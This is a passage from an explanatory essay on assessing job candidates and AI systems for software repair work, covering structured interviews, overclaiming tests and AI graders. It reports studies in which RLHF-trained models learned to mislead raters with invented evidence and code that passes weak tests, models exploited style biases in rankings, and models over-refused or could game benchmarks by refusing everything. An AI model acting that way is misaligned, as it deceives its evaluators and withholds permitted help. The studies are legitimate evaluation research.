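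Participants did respond sensibly to phrases such as "I am not sure". When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates became more accurate. So how confident an AI system sounds can be informative if its developer makes its wording match its internal confidence, but the firm can't assume the developer has done this. An expert programmer would also rely less on how the system sounds than these participants did, because a programmer can check a proposed repair against the code.

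### Training on approval

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer adjusts the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. If raters sometimes mistake a convincing answer for a correct one, this training may reward the model for being convincing.

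Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two small models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten programming students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The correct verdicts came from people who worked without a time limit.

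| Task and training reward | Change in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, based on ratings of similar answers | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, based on public votes between chatbots | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, based on the two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed the models' accuracy, but the reading model now defended wrong answers more consistently and with more believable invented evidence. Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the original model's program, but only the original's failed the student's checks. The firm could be fooled in the same way if it tried out a refund repair on two or three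 simple invoices.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) casts doubt on much of this because it found serious faults in the training set-up. The software cut the reading passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, and the model that gave out the rewards never received the passages. The reading model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and nothing penalised it for being wrong. The software also cut short about 30% to 35% of the programming problems.

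Chandna and colleagues repeated the version based on public votes, with the full passages and a newer model. This time training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human judgements, the other reading version or the programming experiment, and they accept that training on approval gives a model some incentive to mislead. The original judgements are still evidence that such models can mislead people. But the training results mainly apply to tasks where neither the model nor the rater has the information to answer correctly, and they provide little evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect.

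Training on preferences doesn't always make a model more persuasive, either. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained a small model in stages and had 835 people read political arguments from different versions of it or from other sources. Training on examples of persuasive writing increased the change in readers' opinions by 0.30 standard deviations. Further training on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments added only 0.03, which could easily be due to chance.

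### Public votes between chatbots

Some public rankings of AI systems work like very short unstructured interviews. A visitor types any question, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. Chatbot Arena is the best-known example. *Does style matter?* (2024), an analysis by the site's organisers at LMSYS, reports that the ranking changed after adjusting for length and formatting, and that length had the largest effect.

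To make such an adjustment, analysts estimate a strength for each model and a weight for each feature of style:

log odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + weight × difference in style

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied this method to about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site, covering 116 models. With length and other features of style held constant, an answer that used one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, and an answer with one standard deviation more variety of vocabulary had 17% higher odds. Between two evenly matched models, these differences would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 53% and 54%, respectively.

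Small advantages add up when a model uses the same style in every answer. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, and gpt-oss-120b, which uses heavy formatting, fell 48 places. But Zilinskas and colleagues found no sign that the adjusted ranking agreed better with other measures of ability. Good formatting can make an answer more useful, and a longer answer may be more complete, so adjusting for them can also remove real differences in quality.

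Experiments with deliberate errors are easier to interpret. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare answers with known flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Scoring accuracy separately from other qualities made the language models much better at judging accuracy, but produced no significant improvement among the crowd workers.

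Models can also learn these preferences. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that biased examples making up less than 1% of the training data are enough to create a significant bias towards particular formats, and that models can climb public rankings by exploiting such biases. A high place in a ranking by votes is therefore weaker evidence for the firm than the same place in a test that checks whether repairs work.

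### AI systems against expert persuaders

AI systems now persuade people better than experts do, at least in text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss British policy questions with either an AI system or a human, and measured how far their opinions moved on a 100-point scale. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and prepared for three weeks, but the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than they did. After the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, the gap was still 4.1 points.

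The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

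Listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated (.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. This suggests that the firm shouldn't be impressed when an AI system lists twelve possible causes of the refund bug and a programmer lists three. The firm can ask both for answers of the same length, but it will still need to check the claims. The study doesn't show that an AI system will exaggerate its own skills, because the researchers had told the AI systems to persuade, and the setting was a policy debate rather than a job interview.

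### When talk is good evidence

Fluency carries some information about people. The coefficient for unstructured interviews is low but above zero, and the candidates who faked more in Roth and colleagues' study also spoke less fluently. Good talk comes more easily to able people, as credentials do in Spence's model, because a programmer who has traced many database faults doesn't have to invent the details. But an AI system can draw on thousands of written accounts of such repairs, so it can easily describe one whether or not it can carry one out.

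In some jobs, conversation is also the work. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with 18 professional fundraisers from a company that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After a text conversation with a fundraiser or an AI system, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the fundraisers raised average donations by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. A charity that wants to raise money by text message could learn a lot from a trial like this, because it measures donations rather than how convincing someone seemed. The charity would still need to check that the claims were true and that donors kept giving. When the researchers offered a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect from either.

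Repairing accounting software involves some of this work, since someone has to explain to the finance staff why last month's refund total has changed. The firm can test that separately by having each candidate explain a finished repair to an accounts clerk, then asking the clerk which reports need correcting.

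## Asking everyone the same questions and scoring the answers blind

An interviewer who improvises can't compare candidates well, because each candidate answers different questions. Structured interviews fix the questions and the scoring in advance, so most of the work happens before anyone meets a candidate. Their average validity coefficient is .42.

### Writing the questions

The firm starts with a job analysis, a description of what the job involves and what people need to do it well. For defect repair, that includes reproducing a fault, reading other people's database queries, testing a change and telling the finance staff which figures will look different. The firm then collects critical incidents by asking people who know the work about specific times someone did it very well or very badly. The finance manager might recall a programmer who corrected a tax query and tested it only on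 new invoices. The correction also changed totals in two reports the auditors already had, and the auditors noticed before the firm did.

An incident like this is more useful than a phrase such as "attention to detail", because it shows what a careful person does that a careless one doesn't. Hough and Oswald (2023), in *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence*, argue that structured interviews owe much of their advantage in predicting performance to covering the same skills as the later performance ratings. This match is much more likely if the employer has analysed the job first.

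The firm can turn the incident into a question that it puts to every candidate in the same words:

> You have found the query that counts some refunds twice. Fixing it will change totals in reports that the auditors already have. The finance manager closes the month in two hours and wants the query fixed by then. What do you do?

It then writes an example answer for each score.

| Score | Example answer |
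|---|---|
| 5 | Tests the correction on a copy of the data, reruns the old reports and lists every total that changes. If two hours is too short, offers the manager a labelled manual adjustment for this month and releases the correction afterwards. |
| 4 | Tests on a copy, reruns last month's report and warns the manager that earlier totals may change, but doesn't find out which. |
| 3 | Tests on a copy with a few refunds, releases the correction and plans to look at the old reports later. |
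| 2 | Changes the live query after saving the old version, and checks that the new total looks about right. |
| 1 | Changes the live query at once and tells nobody. |

The scale gives no credit for confidence or polish, so a candidate who speaks haltingly but mentions the old reports will score higher than a smooth speaker who forgets them. One question covers only a small part of the job, so the firm would write several questions based on different incidents.

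### Scoring the answers

Each interviewer writes down a score for every answer before talking to the others. If one of them starts by saying how impressive the candidate was, the others' scores will partly reflect that opinion.

Independent scores are worth having because averaging cancels out some of each person's quirks. If r is the reliability of one rater, meaning the correlation we would expect between two raters' scores, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

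reliability of the average = k·r ÷ (1 + (k − 1)·r)

If one rater's scores have a reliability of .50, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of 1.5 ÷ 2 = .75. Averaging two raters gives .67 and averaging five gives .83, so each extra rater adds less. The validity coefficient rises with the square root of the reliability. If one rater's scores correlated with performance at .30, the average of three would correlate with it at .30 × √(.75 ÷ .50), or about .37.

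The formula treats whatever the raters have in common as accurate. If all three like the candidate's accent, their agreement makes the scores look more reliable without making them better at predicting performance. Employers often fail to guard against this. Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues (2014), in *The Structured Employment Interview*, reviewed descriptions of 104 structured interviews and found that 45% used several interviewers, but only 4% included a rule against discussing candidates between interviews.

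### Which parts of the structure help

Most of the evidence concerns structured interviews as a whole. Levashina and colleagues discuss 15 parts of structure and call for more research on what each one adds. There is some separate evidence for the rating scale. Across 19 studies of interviews about past behaviour, those that used scales with example answers had an average validity coefficient of .35, compared with .26 for those without. The two groups were different interviews in different workplaces, so the ones with scales may also have been better in other ways. Another study found that ratings were less open to bias against disabled candidates when a five-point scale had an example at every point instead of only at the two ends.

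A more recent meta-analysis, Wingate, Bourdage and Steel (2025), *Evaluating interview criterion-related validity for distinct constructs*, appears less favourable to interviews. According to Recruiting News Network's *Are Job Interviews Failing Us?* (2024), the meta-analysis covers over 30,000 people and finds that interviews explain about 9% of the variance in job performance. The article wrongly concludes that interviews don't predict performance. The share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, so 9% corresponds to a correlation of .30, which lies between the earlier figures for unstructured and structured interviews. An employer who used such an interview and hired the top-scoring tenth of applicants could expect them to perform about half a standard deviation above the average applicant. A single figure for all interviews can't show which parts of the structure are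 worth keeping.

The case for fixed questions, example answers and independent scores therefore rests partly on logic. Structure also has a drawback with human candidates, who tend to find these interviews harder. In one study of students applying for short-term jobs, those who had more structured interviews were less inclined to accept an offer.

### Past behaviour and hypothetical cases

The refund question is hypothetical, since it asks what the candidate would do. The firm could instead ask about past behaviour: "Tell me about a time when you changed code behind figures that people had already relied on. What did you check first, and what happened?" The same scale would work for both questions with small changes.

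Oostrom, Melchers and colleagues describe hypothetical questions as work dilemmas in which the desired response isn't easy to spot. This is why the refund question has a deadline. Without one, nearly everyone would promise to check the old reports.

Older research favoured hypothetical questions, which did best in McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues (1994), *The Validity of Employment Interviews*, which pooled 245 coefficients from 86,311 people. Two meta-analyses from the early 2000s, both cited by Levashina and colleagues, slightly favour questions about past behaviour, with raw coefficients of .31 compared with .25 or .26 for hypothetical questions. Questions about past behaviour also did better for complex jobs, at .31 compared with .18 in one analysis and .23 in the other. Repairing accounting software is fairly complex work, so the firm should include questions about past behaviour when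 it interviews programmers.

It should probably keep some hypothetical questions too, because they seem to measure different things from questions about the past. Answers to hypothetical questions mainly reflect job knowledge or reasoning ability, while answers about the past reflect experience and perhaps some aspects of personality. Oostrom and colleagues point out that nobody has settled why hypothetical questions predict performance. One possible reason is that people who can work out what an interviewer wants can also work out what a job requires.

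### Follow-up questions

Many interviewers follow up with "Why?" or "Could you elaborate?" Levashina and Campion expected such questions to make lying harder, and tested this with 151 students doing practice interviews for a careers course. Each student answered 14 questions, ten of which were about past behaviour for some students and hypothetical situations for others. In about half of the interviews, the interviewer asked at least one general follow-up after every question. In the rest, the interviewer was not allowed to ask any. Afterwards, the students anonymously rated how much they had faked, using the researchers' scale from 1 to 5.

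Follow-up questions increased average faking from 1.52 to 1.91, about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Students also faked more on hypothetical questions (1.83) than on questions about the past (1.62), though the two groups hardly differed in outright invention. Average faking was lowest in past-behaviour interviews without follow-ups (1.41) and highest in hypothetical interviews with follow-ups (1.98).

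When the researchers talked to students informally afterwards, they learned that students had taken the follow-ups as hints about which answers mattered. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and a simpler one is that students who have to say more have more opportunities to exaggerate. All the averages were below 2 ("to a little extent"), and the students were practising for a course grade, not competing for a job.

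With these follow-ups, interviewers asked candidates to say more, but nobody could check the answers. A programmer who claims to have rerun the old reports might find it harder to bluff if the interviewer asked which report changed, by how much, and who could confirm it. Levashina and colleagues propose that interviewers would reduce faking by asking for numbers or for someone who can verify the story, or by making the problem harder with questions such as "What would you do if this didn't work?" Their review includes no interview experiment that tests this proposal. The closest evidence comes from written questionnaires about people's backgrounds, where requiring supporting detail reduced faking. Until there is better evidence, Levashina and colleagues advise interviewers to use only neutral follow-ups planned in advance, and only when an answer is clearly incomplete or off the point, or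 when the candidate is shy.

### Putting the questions to an AI system

Much of this is easier with an AI system. The firm can ask the refund question in the same words every time, with no earlier conversation to influence the answer. It can also repeat the question in as many new conversations as it likes, so it doesn't have to rely on a single answer.

In One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick describes asking several models, ten times each, to rate from 1 to 10 how viable it would be to deliver guacamole by drone. Each model's ratings were fairly consistent, but they differed widely between models. Grok rated the idea highly, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 gave it lower ratings. Mollick would have given it a 2 at most. Ten ratings are enough to show how a model tends to judge such ideas, but not which model is right. The firm can learn more from the refund question because it decided in advance what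 a good answer contains.

Repeating one question also leaves some luck in the result, because a model may respond to an accident of the wording. The firm can reduce this by writing several versions that differ only in details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the sentences or the name of the report. If scores vary between versions with a standard deviation of w, and between runs of the same version with a standard deviation of s, then

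standard error = √(w² ÷ versions + s² ÷ total runs)

Suppose w is 0.6 points on the five-point scale and s is 0.5. Thirty runs of one version give a standard error of 0.61. Splitting the same thirty runs evenly across three versions reduces it to 0.36, and splitting them across ten versions reduces it to 0.21.

Follow-up questions need as much care with an AI system as with a person. If someone at the firm asks "What about the old reports?", the system will almost certainly say that it would check them, but that answer is worthless as evidence because the question prompted it. The firm should plan any follow-ups and ask them in every run.

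AI systems also have an advantage on a scale like the firm's, because they can easily list thirty precautions, some of which will match the top example. Limiting every candidate to 150 words makes this harder. The scorers can also require a decision, so an answer that promises to do every check and still meet the deadline doesn't get a 5.

The scorers shouldn't know which answers came from the AI system. Someone else can remove the names, convert everything to plain text and shuffle the answers. For this comparison, the programmers should also answer in writing, since false starts in a transcript of their speech would identify them.

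### When an AI system does the grading

Blind grading by experts takes time. In GDPval, an OpenAI test in which professionals compared AI work with human work, grading took over an hour per question, according to One Useful Thing. Researchers therefore often use language models as graders, but these models have their own biases.

One is a preference for their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions that doctors had asked in the course of their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

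self-preference = average rank from the other seven models − rank from the model that wrote it

Because both ranks are for the same answer, a model can't score high here just by writing good answers. On average, models placed their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other models did. All eight did this, including those whose answers the others ranked among the worst. The preference also appeared when the graders had no list of criteria. Showing the authors' names reduced it by about 0.09 places.

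Hiding names is not enough when the grader is an AI system, because it may still favour text that resembles its own. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that graders favoured their own answers more when they recognised them, especially in coding. The firm should not use the candidate's own model as a grader, and probably not other models from the same company.

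Formatting can also bias models that judge answers. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with formatting such as headings and bullet points. The bias score was the share of choices for the formatted answer minus the share for the plain one, so 0 would mean no preference. Four of the models scored between .40 and .76, and GPT-4o scored .10. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while the same four models chose it 73% to 97% of the time. When answers differed in length, three models preferred the padded ones, GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter ones.

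Soumik found almost no bias towards whichever answer came first. But this test used two identical answers, which a grader can easily call a tie. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), some models that grade images as well as text changed their verdicts when researchers swapped the order. The safest approach is to have the grader compare each pair twice, once in each order.

Soumik tested a combination of swapping the order of the answers, scoring against set criteria and reasoning step by step. The combination raised agreement with human verdicts by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with smaller and less certain gains for the other three models. The human verdicts were preferences, so higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean the graders became better at recognising correct answers.

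The firm can test its grader more directly with a method from *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), which gave wrong answers professional formatting and left the right ones plain. The firm could take twenty answers that its own programmers have already scored, add headings and a confident summary to the bad ones, and see whether the grader scores those higher than before.

### Panels of AI graders

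Three human raters are better than one, so it seems natural to use several AI graders as well. The benefit is smaller because different models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. If the graders' errors have an average correlation of c, then k graders are worth

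effective number of graders = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)·c)

The correlation was .391, so the nine graders were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × .391), or about 2.2, independent ones. Adding similar models could never raise that number above 1 ÷ .391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases, although independent graders of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten other graders, which were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

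Kohli estimates that ten people would be equivalent to four to six independent raters on the same tasks. This comparison favours people because the right answer was the majority human view, so a mistake that most people share would count as correct. The sentences were also often ambiguous, and Kohli notes that graders' errors may be less alike in work such as code review.

A panel does reduce self-preference. The graders in Ansari and colleagues' study favored their own model's answers by an average of 1.22 places, but combining the rankings of all eight would shrink that advantage to about 0.15. If every grader misses the same flaw in a repair plan, though, adding more of them won't reveal it. The firm would learn more by having a programmer score a random sample of the answers and comparing those scores with the panel's.

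### Logs instead of recollections

Questions about past behaviour don't carry over to AI systems. A programmer who describes an old repair may exaggerate or misremember, but something did happen, and a former colleague may be able to confirm it. A language model normally starts a conversation with no record of earlier ones. If the firm asks it about a time it corrected figures that people had relied on, the model can produce a convincing story about a correction that never happened. Some products save notes from earlier sessions for the model to use, but a note may be only the model's own summary of what it did.

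That leaves hypothetical questions. In people, these mainly measure knowledge or reasoning, and they predict performance in complex jobs less well. A high score on the refund question shows that an AI system knows the right procedure, which the firm had little reason to doubt.

To find out what an AI system has done, the firm needs logs, which are automatic records of the commands the system ran and the files it changed. Someone can pick out which of its last fifty repairs altered a published total and count how often it reran the old reports before releasing the change. The firm can score these repairs on the same five-point scale. The logs should come from the software that runs the AI system and cover every job in a given period, so that the vendor can't select the best ones. They should also come from the version the firm intends to use, since a newer model may behave differently.

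## Testing for claims that go beyond knowledge

Asking people what they know is quicker than testing them. The firm could give each programmer a list of database and accounting terms and ask which ones they know, but ticking a term requires no proof, so some candidates will tick terms they don't know. Psychologists deal with this by adding foils, which are invented terms that nobody can know.

*The Over-Claiming Technique* (Paulhus, Harms and colleagues, 2003) describes a questionnaire of 150 names, works, events and products, 30 of which don't exist. People rate their familiarity with each from 0 to 6. The scientific terms include hydroponics, which is real, and cholarine, which is made up.

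### Scoring the claims

Suppose the firm's list has 60 real terms and 20 foils. The hit rate is the share of real terms that a candidate claims to know, and the false-alarm rate is the share of foils that the candidate claims to know.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Real terms claimed | 48 of 60 | 57 of 60 |
| Foils claimed | 2 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Hit rate | .80 | .95 |
| False-alarm rate | .10 | .70 |
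| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.12 | 1.12 |
| Bias, c | 0.22 | -1.08 |

The last two rows come from signal detection theory. It assumes that every term gives the candidate some feeling of familiarity, that real terms feel more familiar on average, and that the candidate claims every term above a personal threshold. If the feelings for real terms and foils follow normal curves with the same spread, then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

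c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where z turns a share into the point on the standard normal curve that has that share below it. For A, z(.80) is 0.84 and z(.10) is −1.28, so d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. This is the distance between the average real term and the average foil, in standard deviations. The bias c shows how far the candidate's threshold is above the midpoint between them, so a cautious candidate has a positive c and a candidate who claims nearly everything has a negative one. (Paulhus and colleagues reverse the sign, so that higher scores mean more overclaiming.)

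B is much worse than A at telling real terms from invented ones, but a manager who counted ticks would prefer B, because B claimed to know 71 terms and A claimed 50.

Twenty foils give only a rough estimate. If A had claimed four instead of two, d′ would have been 1.68. A rate of exactly 0 or 1 has no z value, so scorers usually add half a claim to each count and one item to each total before calculating the rates.

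### Applicants who claimed invented experience

In 1984 Anderson, Warner and Spencer put invented tasks into a questionnaire on which job applicants rated their own experience. Many applicants claimed to have done these tasks, and those who made such claims performed worse on objective tests. Bing and Davison (2021), in *Measuring Faking Using the Overclaiming Instrument*, give "matrixing solvency files" and "dusting votres" as examples of invented tasks.

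*They Don't Do It Often, But They Do It Well*, by Levashina, Morgeson and Campion, is a larger study of 17,368 applicants for entry-level professional jobs in the US government. The researchers hid three invented items among questions about the applicants' backgrounds. Five experts had reviewed the items, and the researchers had searched online to make sure the names meant nothing. The employer warned applicants that it could check their answers and reject anyone who lied.

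Even so, 24% claimed at least one of the three. Only 2% said they had used Form INTL-453 to request information from a government agency, a claim an employer could easily check. Nine percent claimed the Wentzel Technique for budget problems, on a question that required a written explanation. Twenty-one percent claimed Johnson's Dyadic Approach to avoiding conflict, on a question that asked only to what extent they had used it.

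The table compares these applicants with those who claimed none of the items, in standard deviations.

| Invented items claimed | Share of applicants | Self-reported background | Job knowledge test | Verbal ability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 16% | +.35 | -.31 | -.42 |
| Two | 7% | +.65 | -.49 | -.60 |
| Three | 1% | +.91 | -.94 | -1.19 |

An employer who relied on the background questions alone would have favoured the people who knew less. The study didn't measure how applicants went on to perform in the job.

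### Lying, carelessness or false familiarity

People also claim to know foils when they have little to gain. In an international school survey in 2012, 15-year-olds rated how well they understood 16 mathematical concepts, including the invented "proper number", "subjunctive scaling" and "declarative fraction". *Bullshitters. Who Are They and What Do We Know about Their Lives?* (Jerrim, Parker and Shure, 2019) analysed the answers of more than 40,000 pupils in nine English-speaking countries and found that those who claimed to know the invented concepts were also overconfident in other ways. But someone who has studied proper fractions could honestly believe they have come across a proper number, so a foil shouldn't sound too much like a real term.

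Paulhus and colleagues think habitual overclaimers believe their own claims. In their studies, people with high bias scores tended to be more narcissistic, but didn't score higher on a scale of deliberate impression management. Some exaggeration was also deliberate, because students claimed more when the researchers asked them to make a good impression, even though they knew the list contained foils.

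Applicants may also claim invented items out of carelessness. Morgeson, Delaney-Klinger and colleagues note in *Self-Presentation Processes in Job Analysis* that some researchers have used such items to measure exaggeration and others to measure inattention. Levashina and colleagues tried to separate the two by reading 50 explanations from applicants who said they used the Wentzel Technique often or very often. Of these, 44% were blank, although the applicants had completed others on the same page, and 14% indicated that the applicant didn't recognise the technique. One applicant wrote: "Don't know what the technique is, but have most likely used it often." The researchers conclude that the claims were probably intentional, though this applicant seems to have exaggerated without trying to hide it.

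Experiments on whether overclaiming reveals dishonest job applications have had mixed results. Bing and Davison describe one in which 208 students answered as if they were applying to a university. Claims to know foils didn't predict grades by themselves (.03), but including them made self-reported ambition a better predictor. The resulting formula was

predicted grade average = 1.208 + .045 × admission test + .280 × ambition − .096 × foil score

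If two applicants both have a test score of 30 and an ambition score of 4, the formula predicts 3.31 for one with a foil score of 3.8 and 3.56 for one with a foil score of 1.2. In effect, it treats some of the first applicant's ambition as exaggeration. A similar experiment by Feeney and Goffin found almost no link between overclaiming and faking, but its participants imagined applying for a retail job, where academic knowledge would hardly help.

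Dunlop, Bourdage and colleagues (2019), in *Liar! Liar! (when Stakes are Higher)*, tested whether this difference matters. They asked 252 people to fill in two lists twice, once honestly and once as if applying to be an accounts clerk, with the order varied. Pretending to apply raised overclaiming by 0.75 standard deviations on the list of job-related terms and by 0.43 on the list of unrelated academic terms. The firm should therefore choose foils that sound like database or accounting terms.

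Dunlop and colleagues also advertised a short, well-paid online task for people who knew about politics, and gave it to everyone who applied. Workers earned an extra dollar for each political proposal they commented on, and were supposed to skip any they didn't know. Those who had overclaimed in their applications were more likely to comment on a proposal that didn't exist, but their comments on obscure real proposals were no worse than other people's. Workers with higher sensitivity scores, who were better at telling real terms from foils, wrote better comments on those real proposals.

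The firm can use d′ as a quick test of knowledge. A strongly negative c is a reason to check a programmer's other claims, but the evidence is too weak to justify rejecting someone for it.

### Nonsense questions for AI systems

Questions that make no sense can serve as foils for an AI system. Peter Gostev's BullshitBench has 100 of them, written in the real vocabulary of software, finance, law, medicine and physics. One, quoted in AI Productivity's *Claude Dominates "Bullshit Benchmark"*, is how much of the variation in a company's quarterly earnings comes from the font weight of its invoices and how much from the colours of its financial dashboards.

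Arena, which runs public votes between chatbots, reported results for 88 configurations of models available in early 2026. Three AI judges decided whether each answer clearly rejected the question, partly recognised the problem or treated the question as valid.

| Model | Questions clearly rejected |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| Grok 4.20 (multi-agent beta) | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
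| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| Mistral Large | 2% |

In May 2026 Gostev added the chat version of GPT-5.5, which clearly rejected 34 of the 100 questions and partly challenged another 39, according to petergpt's *BullshitBench v2*. Developers have since replaced several of these models.

Longer reasoning didn't reliably help, and it made results worse in several model families. Arena suggests that reasoning training rewards models for solving whatever problem they are given, so the extra reasoning goes into building an answer.

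Claude Sonnet 4.6, the top scorer, was also one of the three judges, and AI graders tend to favour their own answers. This bias is unlikely to explain its 43-point lead over OpenAI's and Google's best models, since the other two judges were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it could affect closer comparisons. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2* also notes that about 6% of the answers in the worst category contain explicit signs that the model had noticed the nonsense. The score therefore measures how a model responds and underestimates how often it detects a problem. An instruction to challenge odd requests might fix some of these failures.

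The firm's staff will rarely ask nonsense questions, but they may well ask questions with a false premise. In 2022 Xinyan Velocity Yu and colleagues found that about a quarter of the questions they collected from Reddit assumed something untrue. A finance manager might ask how to change the nightly archive job so that the month-end report stops counting refunds twice, when the report doesn't use the archive. A good system would check where the report gets its data and tell the manager that it doesn't come from the archive before changing anything.

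The firm is well placed to write such questions because it knows its own software and outsiders don't. *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) used the same advantage by asking 29 models about Monperrus's own life. AI graders given the correct biography identified most of the false statements, scoring .93 out of 1 on a measure that counts both missed errors and false alarms. The firm has to give the system the access it would have at work for the test to be fair, since a question about files the system can't open only tests whether it admits it can't open them.

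### Passing by training, or by refusing

Arena concludes that developers can probably train models to reject nonsense, based mainly on how far recent Claude models are ahead of the rest. Scores for Claude models rose from 43% for Opus 4.1 to 91% for Sonnet 4.6. Larger models tend to do better, but DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), did far worse than Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion.

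A developer could do this by generating thousands of nonsense questions and rewarding answers that reject them. The model might then score well on the benchmark because it learned to check whether a question makes sense, or because it learned to recognize common patterns in the test questions, such as two unrelated things joined by a technical phrase. In the second case, it might still accept the finance manager's claim about the archive.

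A model could even get a perfect score by refusing every question. Refusal rates vary widely, at least when models refuse for safety reasons. In *RefusalBench*, Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic (2026) gave 19 leading models the same 141 prompts about biological research, and refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The prompts come in groups of three with the same framing but different levels of risk, so the results show whether a model refuses the dangerous requests or just refuses often. The researchers also included 15 prompts that every model should refuse, and three models failed to refuse even those.

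The firm could likewise pair each nonsense question with a sensible one that looks similar. "Could the font on our invoices change the refund totals?" sounds as silly as the question about earnings, but the answer may be yes if the software reads scanned invoices and the font makes an 8 look like a 3.

We can measure sensitivity and bias here too, if we count an answer as a claim that the question makes sense. A system that answers 5% of the nonsense questions and 5% of the sensible ones rejects 95% of the nonsense, but its sensitivity (d′) is 0 because it can't tell the two kinds apart. Its bias (c) is 1.64 because it refuses nearly everything.

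### Giving credit for "I don't know"

When a question makes sense but is too hard for the system, the system should admit that it doesn't know. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a score. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues argued that this scoring encourages developers to build models that guess, and proposed penalties for wrong answers.

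Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses w, and "I don't know" earns 0. A system with a probability p of being right should expect

expected score from answering = p − (1 − p) × w

Guessing raises the expected score only if p, the chance of being right, is above w ÷ (1 + w), where w is the penalty for a wrong answer. A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile above 50%, and a penalty of 3 makes it worthwhile above 75%. If a bad repair costs the firm three times as much as a good one saves, a penalty of 3 would suit its test. Testers need to give the system the penalty in advance, or it can't decide when to answer.

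The choice of penalty can reverse a ranking. In September 2025 OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5 thinking mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Didn't answer | 1% | 52% |
| Score with no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | -51 | -4 |

The older o4-mini scores slightly higher than the newer model if wrong answers aren't penalised, but much lower if each one loses a point. With the penalty, a system that refused every question would score 0 and beat both. The same problem affects AA-Omniscience, a 6,000-question test from Artificial Analysis that also takes off a point for each wrong answer. When it came out in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the best scored 4.8 on a scale from −100 to 100. The firm testing the systems should therefore look at the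 share of right answers as well as the penalised score, and include some questions that any suitable system can answer.

### Predicting success before trying

Admitting ignorance is a simple kind of self-prediction. The firm could get a more detailed prediction by asking each candidate, before they start work on a particular defect, to estimate their chance of repairing it.

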